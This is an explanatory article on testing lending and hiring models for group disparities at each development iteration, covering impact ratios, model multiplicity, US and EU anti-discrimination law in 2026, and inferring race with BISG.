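# Disparity testing during model development: comparing selection rates across groups at each iteration

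## What disparity testing is and who requires it

Disparity testing compares the share of each group that a decision procedure selects. Lenders, employers, landlords and insurers use statistical models to decide, or help decide, whom to accept. Developers can test any such model this way, either once when it is finished or every time they change it. Much of the practice developed in US lending and hiring, where courts have considered the effects of a selection rule as well as the motive behind it since 1971.

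A hypothetical lender receives 8,000 applications and runs them through a model that predicts who will repay. Of the applicants, 2,000 belong to a protected group, whose treatment the lender wants to check, and 6,000 belong to the reference group used for comparison.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 6,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Protected group | 2,000 | 760 | 38% |

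The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision, here a loan. The selection-rate gap is the reference group's rate minus the protected group's, in percentage points, here 50 − 38 = 12 points. The impact ratio, or adverse impact ratio, is the protected group's rate divided by the reference group's, here 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. At a 50% selection rate, the protected group would have received 1,000 loans, 240 more than it did. While the reference rate stays at 50%, every 20 additional approvals in the protected group raise its rate by one point and the impact ratio by 0.02.

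These figures don't show why the gap exists. The protected group may have lower incomes on average, or the lender may have trained the model on records that understate how reliably the group's members repay. To find out, the lender has to look at how it built the model.

### How developers build a model, and what changes between iterations

The developer first decides what to predict, for instance whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years. The developer then gathers records of past borrowers, each with a set of features (income, existing debts, length of credit history) and the known outcome, cleans the records, fills in missing entries and chooses which features to use. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new applicant a score. The lender picks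 a score cut-off and approves everyone at or above it.

Before training, the developer sets some records aside as a test set. Because the model never learns from these records, its performance on them indicates how it will perform on new people. The developer can use the same records to check for disparity by scoring them, applying the cut-off and counting approvals by group. The person doing the count needs to know each person's group, but the model does not need it as an input.

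Most developers build more than one version of a model, each time changing something, retraining and measuring the result. They might drop a feature, find a better way to fill in missing incomes, or alter a hyperparameter, a setting that governs training, such as how many branches a decision tree may grow. Every change shifts people's scores a little. If the cut-off for a loan is 620, an applicant who scored 618 may now score 623 and get the loan, while someone else drops from 621 to 617 and is refused. If many people in the protected group score close to the cut-off, a change that barely affects overall accuracy can move the group's selection rate by several percentage points.

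Testing at each iteration therefore gives the developer more information than a single audit of the finished model. The audit would give the lender one impact ratio, 0.76. It would not show which decision produced the gap, or whether a version the team discarded three weeks earlier had a smaller one. With a figure for every iteration, the developer can see that the ratio fell when, say, a new feature was added, and can go back to the previous version. Changes after a final audit also take more work, because by then the lender has usually documented the model, had it reviewed and integrated it into its systems, and has to redo part of that work.

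### Model multiplicity

Disparity testing during development is useful largely because most prediction problems have many models with nearly equal accuracy that decide differently about individuals and groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity. A developer may therefore be able to choose a model with smaller disparities without losing much accuracy.

In a pool of ten loan applicants, five are men and five are women, and three of each would repay. Model A approves all three men who would repay, one man who would not, and two of the three women who would. Model B approves two of the three men who would repay, the same man who would not, and all three women who would.

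| | Men approved (of 5) | Women approved (of 5) | Correct decisions (of 10) | Impact ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.00 |

Each model approves six loans and makes two mistakes. They differ only on one man and one woman, both of whom would repay. Model A refuses the woman, and Model B refuses the man. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model and might ship Model A because it came first. Choosing Model B would reduce the disparity, but the man would lose a loan he would have repaid.

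*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and civil rights researchers, treats two models as equivalent when their performance on a given test set differs by less than a small threshold that suits the context. It argues that as long as a model makes more errors than the best possible predictor would, another model exists with similar accuracy and different decisions, because the same number of errors can be spread over a population in more than one way. Some of these other models will have smaller gaps in selection rates. A less discriminatory algorithm (LDA) is a model that serves the same business purpose about as well as the baseline model the developer would otherwise use, with a smaller disparity.

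Black and colleagues expect that a developer who looks for a less discriminatory model will almost always find some improvement, but they don't promise a large one or the least discriminatory model of all. One limit is technical. Two models can disagree about a person only where exactly one of them is wrong, so two models that each err on 1% of people can disagree on at most 2%. For the invented lender, that would be 160 of 8,000 applicants, too few to supply the 240 additional approvals needed to close its gap. A model that errs on 15% of people leaves far more room to reduce the disparity, and they note that models in the areas civil rights law covers often have both high error rates and high disparities. They also name practical limits. Nobody knows in advance which change will reduce a disparity most, and the search takes staff and computing time.

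Developers already try many feature sets and settings to improve accuracy, so alternative models tend to exist whether or not anyone checks them for disparity. According to the paper, counting approvals by group in each run is fairly easy and not burdensome. It also says that without this count, developers are unlikely to find the models with less disparity, because accuracy figures don't identify them.

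### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

Developers measure selection rates because of US law. Three federal statutes matter most: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment; the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers home rentals, sales and mortgages; and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all types of credit.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants and employees more often than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that the requirements were still unlawful. The decision established the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice that disadvantages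 a protected group more than others is unlawful if the employer cannot justify it.

Disparate-impact cases under Title VII now proceed in three steps, according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity; an unbalanced workforce alone is not enough. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

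The pattern in housing and credit has been broadly similar. In a case against the invented lender, a plaintiff would start from the selection rates of 38% and 50% and try to trace the gap to the model. The lender would answer that the model predicts default and that lenders need to predict default. Model multiplicity matters at the third step. If the lender, or the plaintiff's expert, can produce a model that predicts default equally well with an impact ratio of 0.85, the justification for the model at 0.76 looks weak.

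Who must look for that alternative has long been disputed. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court said the plaintiff must prove the alternative, in a passing remark that became the standard framework. The employment agencies' 1978 selection guidelines made a reasonable search for alternatives part of an employer's study of whether a test is valid. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, but on this point it referred back to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision it disliked. Black and colleagues build on this history to propose that companies should have a legal duty to search.

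Disparate treatment, the other form of unlawful discrimination, means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. The State Attorneys General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, dated September 2026, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Using race as a model feature, or setting a lower cut-off for one group, would be disparate treatment. A model can involve one form of discrimination without the other. The lender's model might contain no protected characteristic, and no obvious proxy for one, and still approve 38% of one group and 50% of another.

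The disparate impact and disparate treatment doctrines are in tension once a developer acts on test results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed the others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe it would lose such a suit. Counting approvals by group treats no applicant differently, but choosing a model because of the count is harder to classify. On one view, the developer has only picked the better of two neutral rules before applying either to anyone, which is very different from discarding the results of people who had already taken an exam. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its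 purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reading, a lender could test freely but would still run a legal risk in using the results.

### The law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which commits the federal government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order is in force and directs federal agencies, but it does not amend any statute, and people can still sue under the statutes.

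The most concrete result so far concerns credit. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), and declared that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact liability. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau published the rule on 22 April 2026, unchanged from its November 2025 proposal despite some 64,500 comments, and it took effect on 21 July.

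The CFPB bases its argument on ECOA's text. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and the federal age discrimination statute, whose wording it read as referring to effects, but it has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them. The CFPB finds no such wording in ECOA. It acknowledges that congressional committee reports from the 1970s supported an effects test, and that the Federal Reserve Board relied on them when it wrote the original regulation. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, noting that an agency's rule does not settle what the statute prohibits and that courts have consistently found that ECOA covers disparate impact. In this interview study, staff at regulated lenders almost universally said they were expected to test their models.

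Courts will probably have to decide. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs along with the Legal Defense Fund, reported the suit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such suit. The invented lender's legal exposure depends largely on its product. If it writes mortgages, the Fair Housing Act still exposes it to disparate impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court decision. If it makes car loans or issues credit cards, it faces an unsettled federal question and whatever its states require.

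In employment, the federal government has gone less far because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The statute remains in force, as do the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures for now. The guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats an impact ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional because, it said, they hold employers liable for effects alone and so push them towards decisions based on race. The office would also read Title VII more narrowly at each step of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff would need stronger proof that the practice caused the disparity, the employer would need only a rational business purpose, and the plaintiff would have to bring specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. In its announcement, the Justice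 Department told employers that they could use aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores without fear of liability merely because outcomes differ between groups.

An opinion of this kind guides the executive branch. It does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. An employer that stopped testing because of it could still lose a suit brought by a rejected applicant. This is presumably why Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says it is harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing.

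The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has proposed rescinding the guidelines but has not yet done so. It had sent the proposal to the White House for review by 20 October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland. A group of parents say the county designed a race-neutral admissions policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students still won a larger share of the places than their share of the applicants. The Court will decide whether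 parents in this position must show that the racial group suffered "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant ..." (quoted in Somin, 2026, *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*).

The case concerns how to prove intentional discrimination by a public body, and no lender or employer is a party, so a ruling would not abolish disparate impact claims. But if the parents win, a favourable selection rate would no longer protect a school district from the claim that it chose a neutral rule for its racial effect, and litigants may try to apply that reasoning to companies that choose between models. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* also describes possible consequences for employment law. The Court has not yet heard argument.

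Several states are moving the other way. The attorneys general of Massachusetts, Maryland, New York, California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Vermont and Washington issued joint guidance insisting that disparate impact remains enforceable under federal and state law, and that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite what Congress passed. The guidance is final, but they state that it creates no obligations beyond existing law. It matters in practice because the officials who signed it are the ones who bring the cases.

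Some states also have binding rules. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the association's complaint that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, which is the same problem as in *Ricci*. In hiring, California regulations in force since October 2025 make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone challenges an automated decision. New York City goes further and prescribes the test. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools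 unless an independent auditor has calculated impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year. This yearly audit does not cover the iterations that came before it.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they score creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or price life and health insurance. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The Act doesn't set an impact ratio or a threshold, so each developer must choose a measure and justify it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these.

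## Choosing the test population and assigning people to groups

An impact ratio depends on whom the developer counts as well as on the model. The hypothetical lender gets 0.76 because it counts the 8,000 people who submitted an application, treats approval as selection and knows each person's group. Other common choices would give a ratio of 0.67 or 0.91 for the same decisions. The developer therefore needs to make these choices before the first iteration. Otherwise, a change in the ratio may come from a change in how the developer counts people rather than from the model.

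### Which people to count

The widest pool is everyone who tried to apply, which can include people who never submitted an application. For example, the lender's online form might first ask about income and turn away anyone below a minimum.

| Step | Reference group | Protected group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the form | 6,600 | 2,500 | |
| Passed the income question | 6,000 (91%) | 2,000 (80%) | 0.88 |
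| Approved by the model | 3,000 (50%) | 760 (38%) | 0.76 |
| Approved, as a share of those who started | 45% | 30% | 0.67 |

The ratios of successive steps multiply, so an income minimum with a ratio of 0.88 and a model with a ratio of 0.76 have a combined ratio of 0.67. Moving the income minimum inside the model would therefore lower the model's ratio from 0.76 to 0.67, although every applicant would get the same answer as before. Since a Title VII plaintiff has to trace the disparity to a particular practice, the developer should calculate the ratio for each step separately. The overall ratio is still worth keeping, because the model's ratio leaves out the people whom the income question removed.

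The lender's training records make a poor test population because they cover only people whom an earlier model or a loan officer approved. If the lender scored only these people, the model would approve nearly all of them, and the ratio of selection rates between groups would move towards 1. The developer can score refused applicants too, because counting approvals doesn't require knowing who repaid.

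A lender launching a new product has no applicants yet, so it can buy a sample, such as anonymised files from a credit bureau. But the general public may differ considerably from the people who will apply. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, compared the Los Angeles area's population with the applicants in 54,248 home-purchase mortgage applications made there in 2023. Hispanic people were 45% of the population and 17% of the applicants, while Asian people and Pacific Islanders were 17% of the population and 31% of the applicants. Half of the applicants had incomes of $200,000 or more. A purchased sample may be adequate for early iterations, but the lender should replace it once real applications arrive, because data from development and live use often differ.

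### Which decision counts as selection

A lender's model approves or refuses applicants, but hiring tools more often score or rank people and leave the decision to a recruiter. The developer therefore has to choose the score or rank below which an applicant is effectively rejected. If a tool ranks 500 people and the recruiter opens the first 50 applications, the top 50 count as selected. If the recruiter opens 100, the ratio of selection rates between groups may be different. A developer who doesn't know how far recruiters read can calculate the ratio at several cutoffs. For scoring tools, New York City's rules for Local Law 144 count everyone above the median score as selected, which is simple but may miss a disparity among the top-ranked applicants, who get the interviews.

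In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had to decide what counted as a rejection by pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. Its models give each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommend those above 0.5. Some clients see two categories, while others see three colours or five tiers. The researchers counted "do not recommend" as a rejection because positions drew 2,404 applications on average, more than any recruiter could read. This assumption is reasonable at such volumes, though the researchers did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations. It would be weaker for small pools. The paper cites earlier research in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half.

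### Pooling across jobs and products

A vendor with many clients, or a lender with many products, can add all its results together. Larger counts give steadier rates, but the total can look even when the parts are not. Sarah Bana, one of the authors of the pymetrics study, described to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, a model that selects too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

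| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 1.50 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist in any of the parts. Suppose the lender's 8,000 applications were for two products. It approves 56% of both groups for car loans (2,800 of 5,000 reference-group applicants and 560 of 1,000 protected-group applicants) and 20% of both groups for credit cards (200 of 1,000 in each). The totals are still 3,000 of 6,000 and 760 of 2,000, a ratio of 0.76. The whole gap arises because half of the protected group applied for credit cards, which have the lower approval rate, compared with a sixth of the reference group. The lender in the worked example sells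 only one product, so its 0.76 does describe its model.

Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, found that pooling had hidden disparities. Their data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics had trained a model, using only how people played the games, to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. The company supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the results.

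Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the white rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, and the company's own researchers had earlier published the same conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They recorded adverse impact, the employment-law term for a disparity in selection rates, when a group's rate was less than 0.80 of the most selected group's and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. They corrected for having run hundreds of tests and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

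| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% (39,986) | 14.7% (115,317) |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Dunham gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. The shares of people who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 30.7% for Black applicants and 18.5% for Asian applicants. Pooling similar jobs hid adverse impact almost as much as pooling all jobs. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, above the 0.80 threshold, yet one position in six showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational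 group where the combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.80.

The study covers one vendor with an unusual kind of test, and about 60% of applicants had no race on record. The authors expect that they undercounted disparities because many positions had too little data to test, but applicants who declined to give their race may differ from those who gave it. They could not check whether the recommended applicants did the job better or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model, so the results don't show that any employer broke the law.

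Pymetrics already tried to remove disparities from every model it built. In a study the company paid for, outside researchers had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained under a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues don't explain why disparities appeared anyway. One plausible reason is that the people in the company's test data differed from those who later applied for each job.

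They recommend measuring per position, and note that New York City's official example of an audit appears to merge data from several jobs and even several employers. An employer that buys a tool has its own reason to ask for separate figures, because the hiring firm bears the legal risk, as Bana told Dunham. Vendors may bear some too, since the judge in a suit against Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, has ruled that the law can treat Workday as an employer because it screens applicants for its clients.

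### Which groups to compare

US law protects more characteristics than most developers test. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), ECOA covers race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance and the exercise of consumer credit rights. The Fair Housing Act covers the first five of these, plus disability and familial status. Title VII covers the same five, and a separate statute covers age.

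Lenders mostly test for disparities by race and sex. In a fair-lending interview, one engineer told Black and colleagues that firms were "not very interested" in working out how to test other protected characteristics because regulators were content with what they did. Lenders also lack the data, since they have an accepted way to infer race but nothing comparable for national origin or disability. A lender that reports disparities only for race and sex has usually not tested for others.

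**The reference group.** Lenders usually compare with white applicants for race, with men for sex and with younger applicants for age. Employment guidelines compare every group with whichever has the highest selection rate. In the pymetrics data, 17 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants before the correction for multiple tests, and a developer who always used white applicants as the reference group would have missed all of them. Under the highest-rate rule, a tiny group can set the standard by luck. If a lender approves 9 of 10 applicants from a small group, a group of thousands with a 50% selection rate has a ratio of 0.56. The developer can avoid this by setting a minimum size for the reference group too.

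**Age bands.** The federal age discrimination statute protects workers aged 40 and over, so employers compare applicants in that group with younger ones. In credit, Regulation B defines an elderly applicant as one aged 62 or over, and lenders commonly split at 62. A hiring tool that favours people in their forties and rejects people in their sixties could pass a test that splits only at 40. Counting narrower bands as well can reveal this and takes little extra work.

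**Combinations.** Suppose half of the lender's applicants in each group are women, and its approvals divide as follows:

| | Men | Women | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 1,410 of 3,000 (47%) | 1,590 of 3,000 (53%) | 50% |
| Protected group | 430 of 1,000 (43%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 38% |
| Everyone | 1,840 of 4,000 (46%) | 1,920 of 4,000 (48%) | 47% |

Testing by sex alone shows women receiving loans slightly more often than men, and testing by race alone shows the usual ratio of 0.76. But 33% of protected-group women receive loans, which is 0.62 times the rate for reference-group women. New York City requires auditors of hiring tools to report such combinations. In lending, an engineer interviewed by Black and colleagues described a "2 by 7 matrix", presumably two sexes by seven racial and ethnic categories. With that many groups, a change that helps one group often hurts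 another.

**Minimum sizes.** Testing more groups or jobs separately leaves fewer people in each count. In a group of 30, one more approval raises the selection rate by 3.3 points, which moves the impact ratio by 0.07 if the reference rate is 50%. In the lender's protected group of 2,000, one more approval moves the ratio by 0.001. Significance tests help to judge small groups, but they cannot make up for missing data. The 1978 employment guidelines call for impact calculations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the labour force or the relevant workforce. A group that makes up 1% of applicants reaches 30 people only after 3,000 applications. The developer can combine several months of applications, or combine jobs that use the same model and say so in the report. If the count is still too small, the report should list the group as untested, because readers will take a missing row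 for a pass.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

The most direct method of assigning people to groups is to ask them. US mortgage lenders, for example, must collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. The resulting data can have gaps because people may decline to answer, and in the pymetrics data, some employers had not allowed the company to ask.

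When nobody has asked, lenders infer race, usually with BISG, or Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Health researchers developed it to study disparities in care, and lenders took it up widely after the CFPB described its own use of the method in 2014. It starts from how people with a given surname divide by race in the census, then adjusts for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write the formula this way:

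P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s, g) is the probability that a person with surname s in area g belongs to group r. P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r's whole population that lives in area g. The sum runs over every group, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with a given surname are white and 40% are Black, and a given area is home to 0.01% of white people and 0.04% of Black people. Only the ratio between the two area figures matters, so they can be replaced with 1 and 4. The top of the formula is then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. These sum to 2.2, so the probability that a person with this surname living in this area is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or 73%, up from 40% based on the surname alone.

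The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true because relatives who share a name often live near each other. In *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, Greengard and Gelman (2023) use state voter files, which record which surnames occur where, to reduce this problem. Another problem is that the census often undercounts minority groups and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

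BISG works better for Hispanic and Asian Americans than for Black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans, largely as a legacy of slavery. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, compared BISG with self-reported race for about 28,000 small businesses that received federal pandemic loans. For every Black owner it identified correctly, BISG made more than two mistakes, either missing a Black owner or labelling someone else as Black. According to research cited in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), members of racial minorities in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods are the most likely to be misclassified as white.

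### Turning probabilities into selection rates

To calculate selection rates, testers have to convert BISG's probabilities into counts. They often assign each person to the most likely group, so the applicant in the example counts as Black. Some set a cut-off, such as 80%, and exclude anyone whose probability is below it for every group. Others use weighting, which divides each person among the groups according to the probabilities. The applicant in the example adds 0.73 to the number of Black applicants and 0.27 to the number of white applicants and, if approved, adds the same fractions to the two groups' approvals.

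These methods can give very different answers, as Chen and colleagues show with two invented neighbourhoods. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 members of the reference group and 30 of the protected group, and a lender approves them all. The low-income neighbourhood has 30 members of the reference group and 70 of the protected group, and the lender refuses them all. The true selection rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. The likeliest-group method labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as reference group and everyone in the low-income one as protected group, which gives a gap of 100 points. Weighting gives the correct gap because the lender treats the two groups alike within each neighbourhood.

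The invented lender shows how weighting can fail. Suppose surnames and addresses divide its applicants into 6,000 people with a 10% probability of belonging to the protected group and 2,000 people with a 70% probability. In both sets, the lender approves 50% of the reference group and 38% of the protected group, so it approves 48.8% of the 6,000 and 41.6% of the 2,000. The likeliest-group method uses those two figures as the groups' selection rates, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. Weighting gives 0.91. Both estimates would be above a trigger level of 0.80, although the true ratio, 0.76, is below it.

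A regression can recover the true gap. The approval rate falls by 7.2 points as the probability of belonging to the protected group rises by 60 points, so it would fall by 12 points as that probability goes from 0% to 100%. This works only if names and addresses are linked to approval through group membership alone. In Chen and colleagues' two neighbourhoods, approval depends entirely on the address, so the same calculation gives an impossible gap.

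| | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Approval depends on group | 12 points | 7 | 4 | 12 |

Real lending lies somewhere between these extremes, and the studies differ accordingly. Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 17 million mortgage records from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. They inferred race from addresses alone, since the public files omit surnames. The cut-off method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of people left unclassified from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Chen and colleagues warn against choosing the lower cut-off for its smaller error, which came from two larger errors that happened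 to offset each other.

For small-business loans, BISG understated the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants. Greenwald and colleagues matched about 12,000 applicants on Lendio, an online loan marketplace, to their LinkedIn photographs and trained a program to classify the faces as Black or non-Black. By that measure, lenders approved Black applicants 2.3 percentage points less often than others. BISG put the gap at 1.3 points, understating it by 43%. Race judged from a photograph is also an estimate, but in the pandemic-loan data its correlation with self-reported race was 0.87, compared with 0.52 for BISG.

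Fisher and colleagues tested the regression on their Los Angeles mortgage data, where the true ratio of Black to white approval rates was 0.87. The simpler methods all gave estimates closer to 1. Weighting that started from the area's population was typically off by about 11 points, while the regression, which started from population shares adjusted for applicants' incomes, was typically off by about 2. The comparison somewhat favors the regression, because the public data contain no surnames and the researchers generated them in a way that satisfied the regression's main assumption. In a separate simulation, the regression did worse than the simpler methods once living in one particular area changed the chance of approval by about 30 points.

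Xin and colleagues show that when a regression uses BISG race as a category, a common design in fair lending reviews, each group's measured result mixes the true results of everyone given that label. This tends to pull the minority's figure towards the majority's. But in car insurance data from North Carolina, errors that varied with the racial make-up and wealth of ZIP codes could either enlarge or shrink a disparity.

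These errors don't necessarily cancel out when a developer compares two versions of a model. If the developer removes a feature that tracks neighbourhood, the likeliest-group method may go from overstating the gap to understating it, making the improvement look bigger than it was. Greenwald and colleagues describe a related incentive for lenders judged by BISG, who can improve their figures by approving more non-Black applicants whose names and addresses resemble those of Black applicants, while the real gap narrows much less. A developer who picks the iteration with the best BISG-based ratio could do this without noticing.

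Chen and colleagues offer a remedy that suits model development, which is to base the group probabilities on all the features the model uses. Weighting then has no systematic error, because nothing else influences the decision. This requires reliable data linking those features to race, which few lenders have. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan and colleagues, 2023) presents a correction called BIRDiE that allows address to affect the outcome directly. It assumes only that surname has no effect of its own once race, address and other recorded attributes are known. A developer who can use neither approach can at least keep each person's probabilities fixed across iterations and calculate the ratio by more than one method.

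Better name data are also becoming available. In April 2026 the Census Bureau released racial breakdowns for 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, for 53,616 common first names. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) describes how to estimate race for names outside these lists, using software that groups similar names together. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, replace census counts with lists of names typical of each group, which researchers can compile or generate with a language model. This would extend the method to countries and ethnic groups without published census counts. These changes improve the guess about each person, but a tester still has to choose how to turn the guesses into selection rates.

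### Rules on collecting demographic data

In the US, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race or ethnicity, except for mortgages. Lenders may invite applicants to answer voluntarily, only to check compliance, but Black and colleagues found that lenders generally don't. They have little reason to collect this information because regulators accept BISG estimates, and a lender that does collect it must by law test for discrimination. The CFPB relied on BISG in a 2013 case that cost the car lender Ally $98 million, and critics objected that an estimate of race was too weak a basis for such a penalty.

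A March 2023 CFPB rule required lenders to collect the race, ethnicity and sex of small-business owners, but in November 2025 the bureau proposed to narrow the rule and postpone it to 2028. Employers have more freedom to collect this information. The 1978 guidelines expect them to keep records of applicants by race and sex, and many ask applicants for these details on a voluntary form that recruiters don't see. According to Xin and colleagues, a draft testing framework in Colorado and a New York circular letter both let insurers infer protected characteristics by accepted statistical methods.

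The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other traits, with exceptions such as a person's explicit consent. The ban doesn't cover sex or age, which makes them much easier to test. Inferring a sensitive trait from other data doesn't avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data revealing such a trait indirectly get the same protection.

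Article 10 of the AI Act adds an exception for systems the Act classes as high-risk. A developer may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would extend this permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them. The duty to delete is hard to reconcile with testing at every iteration, since a developer who erases the group data after fixing one version no longer has them to test the next.

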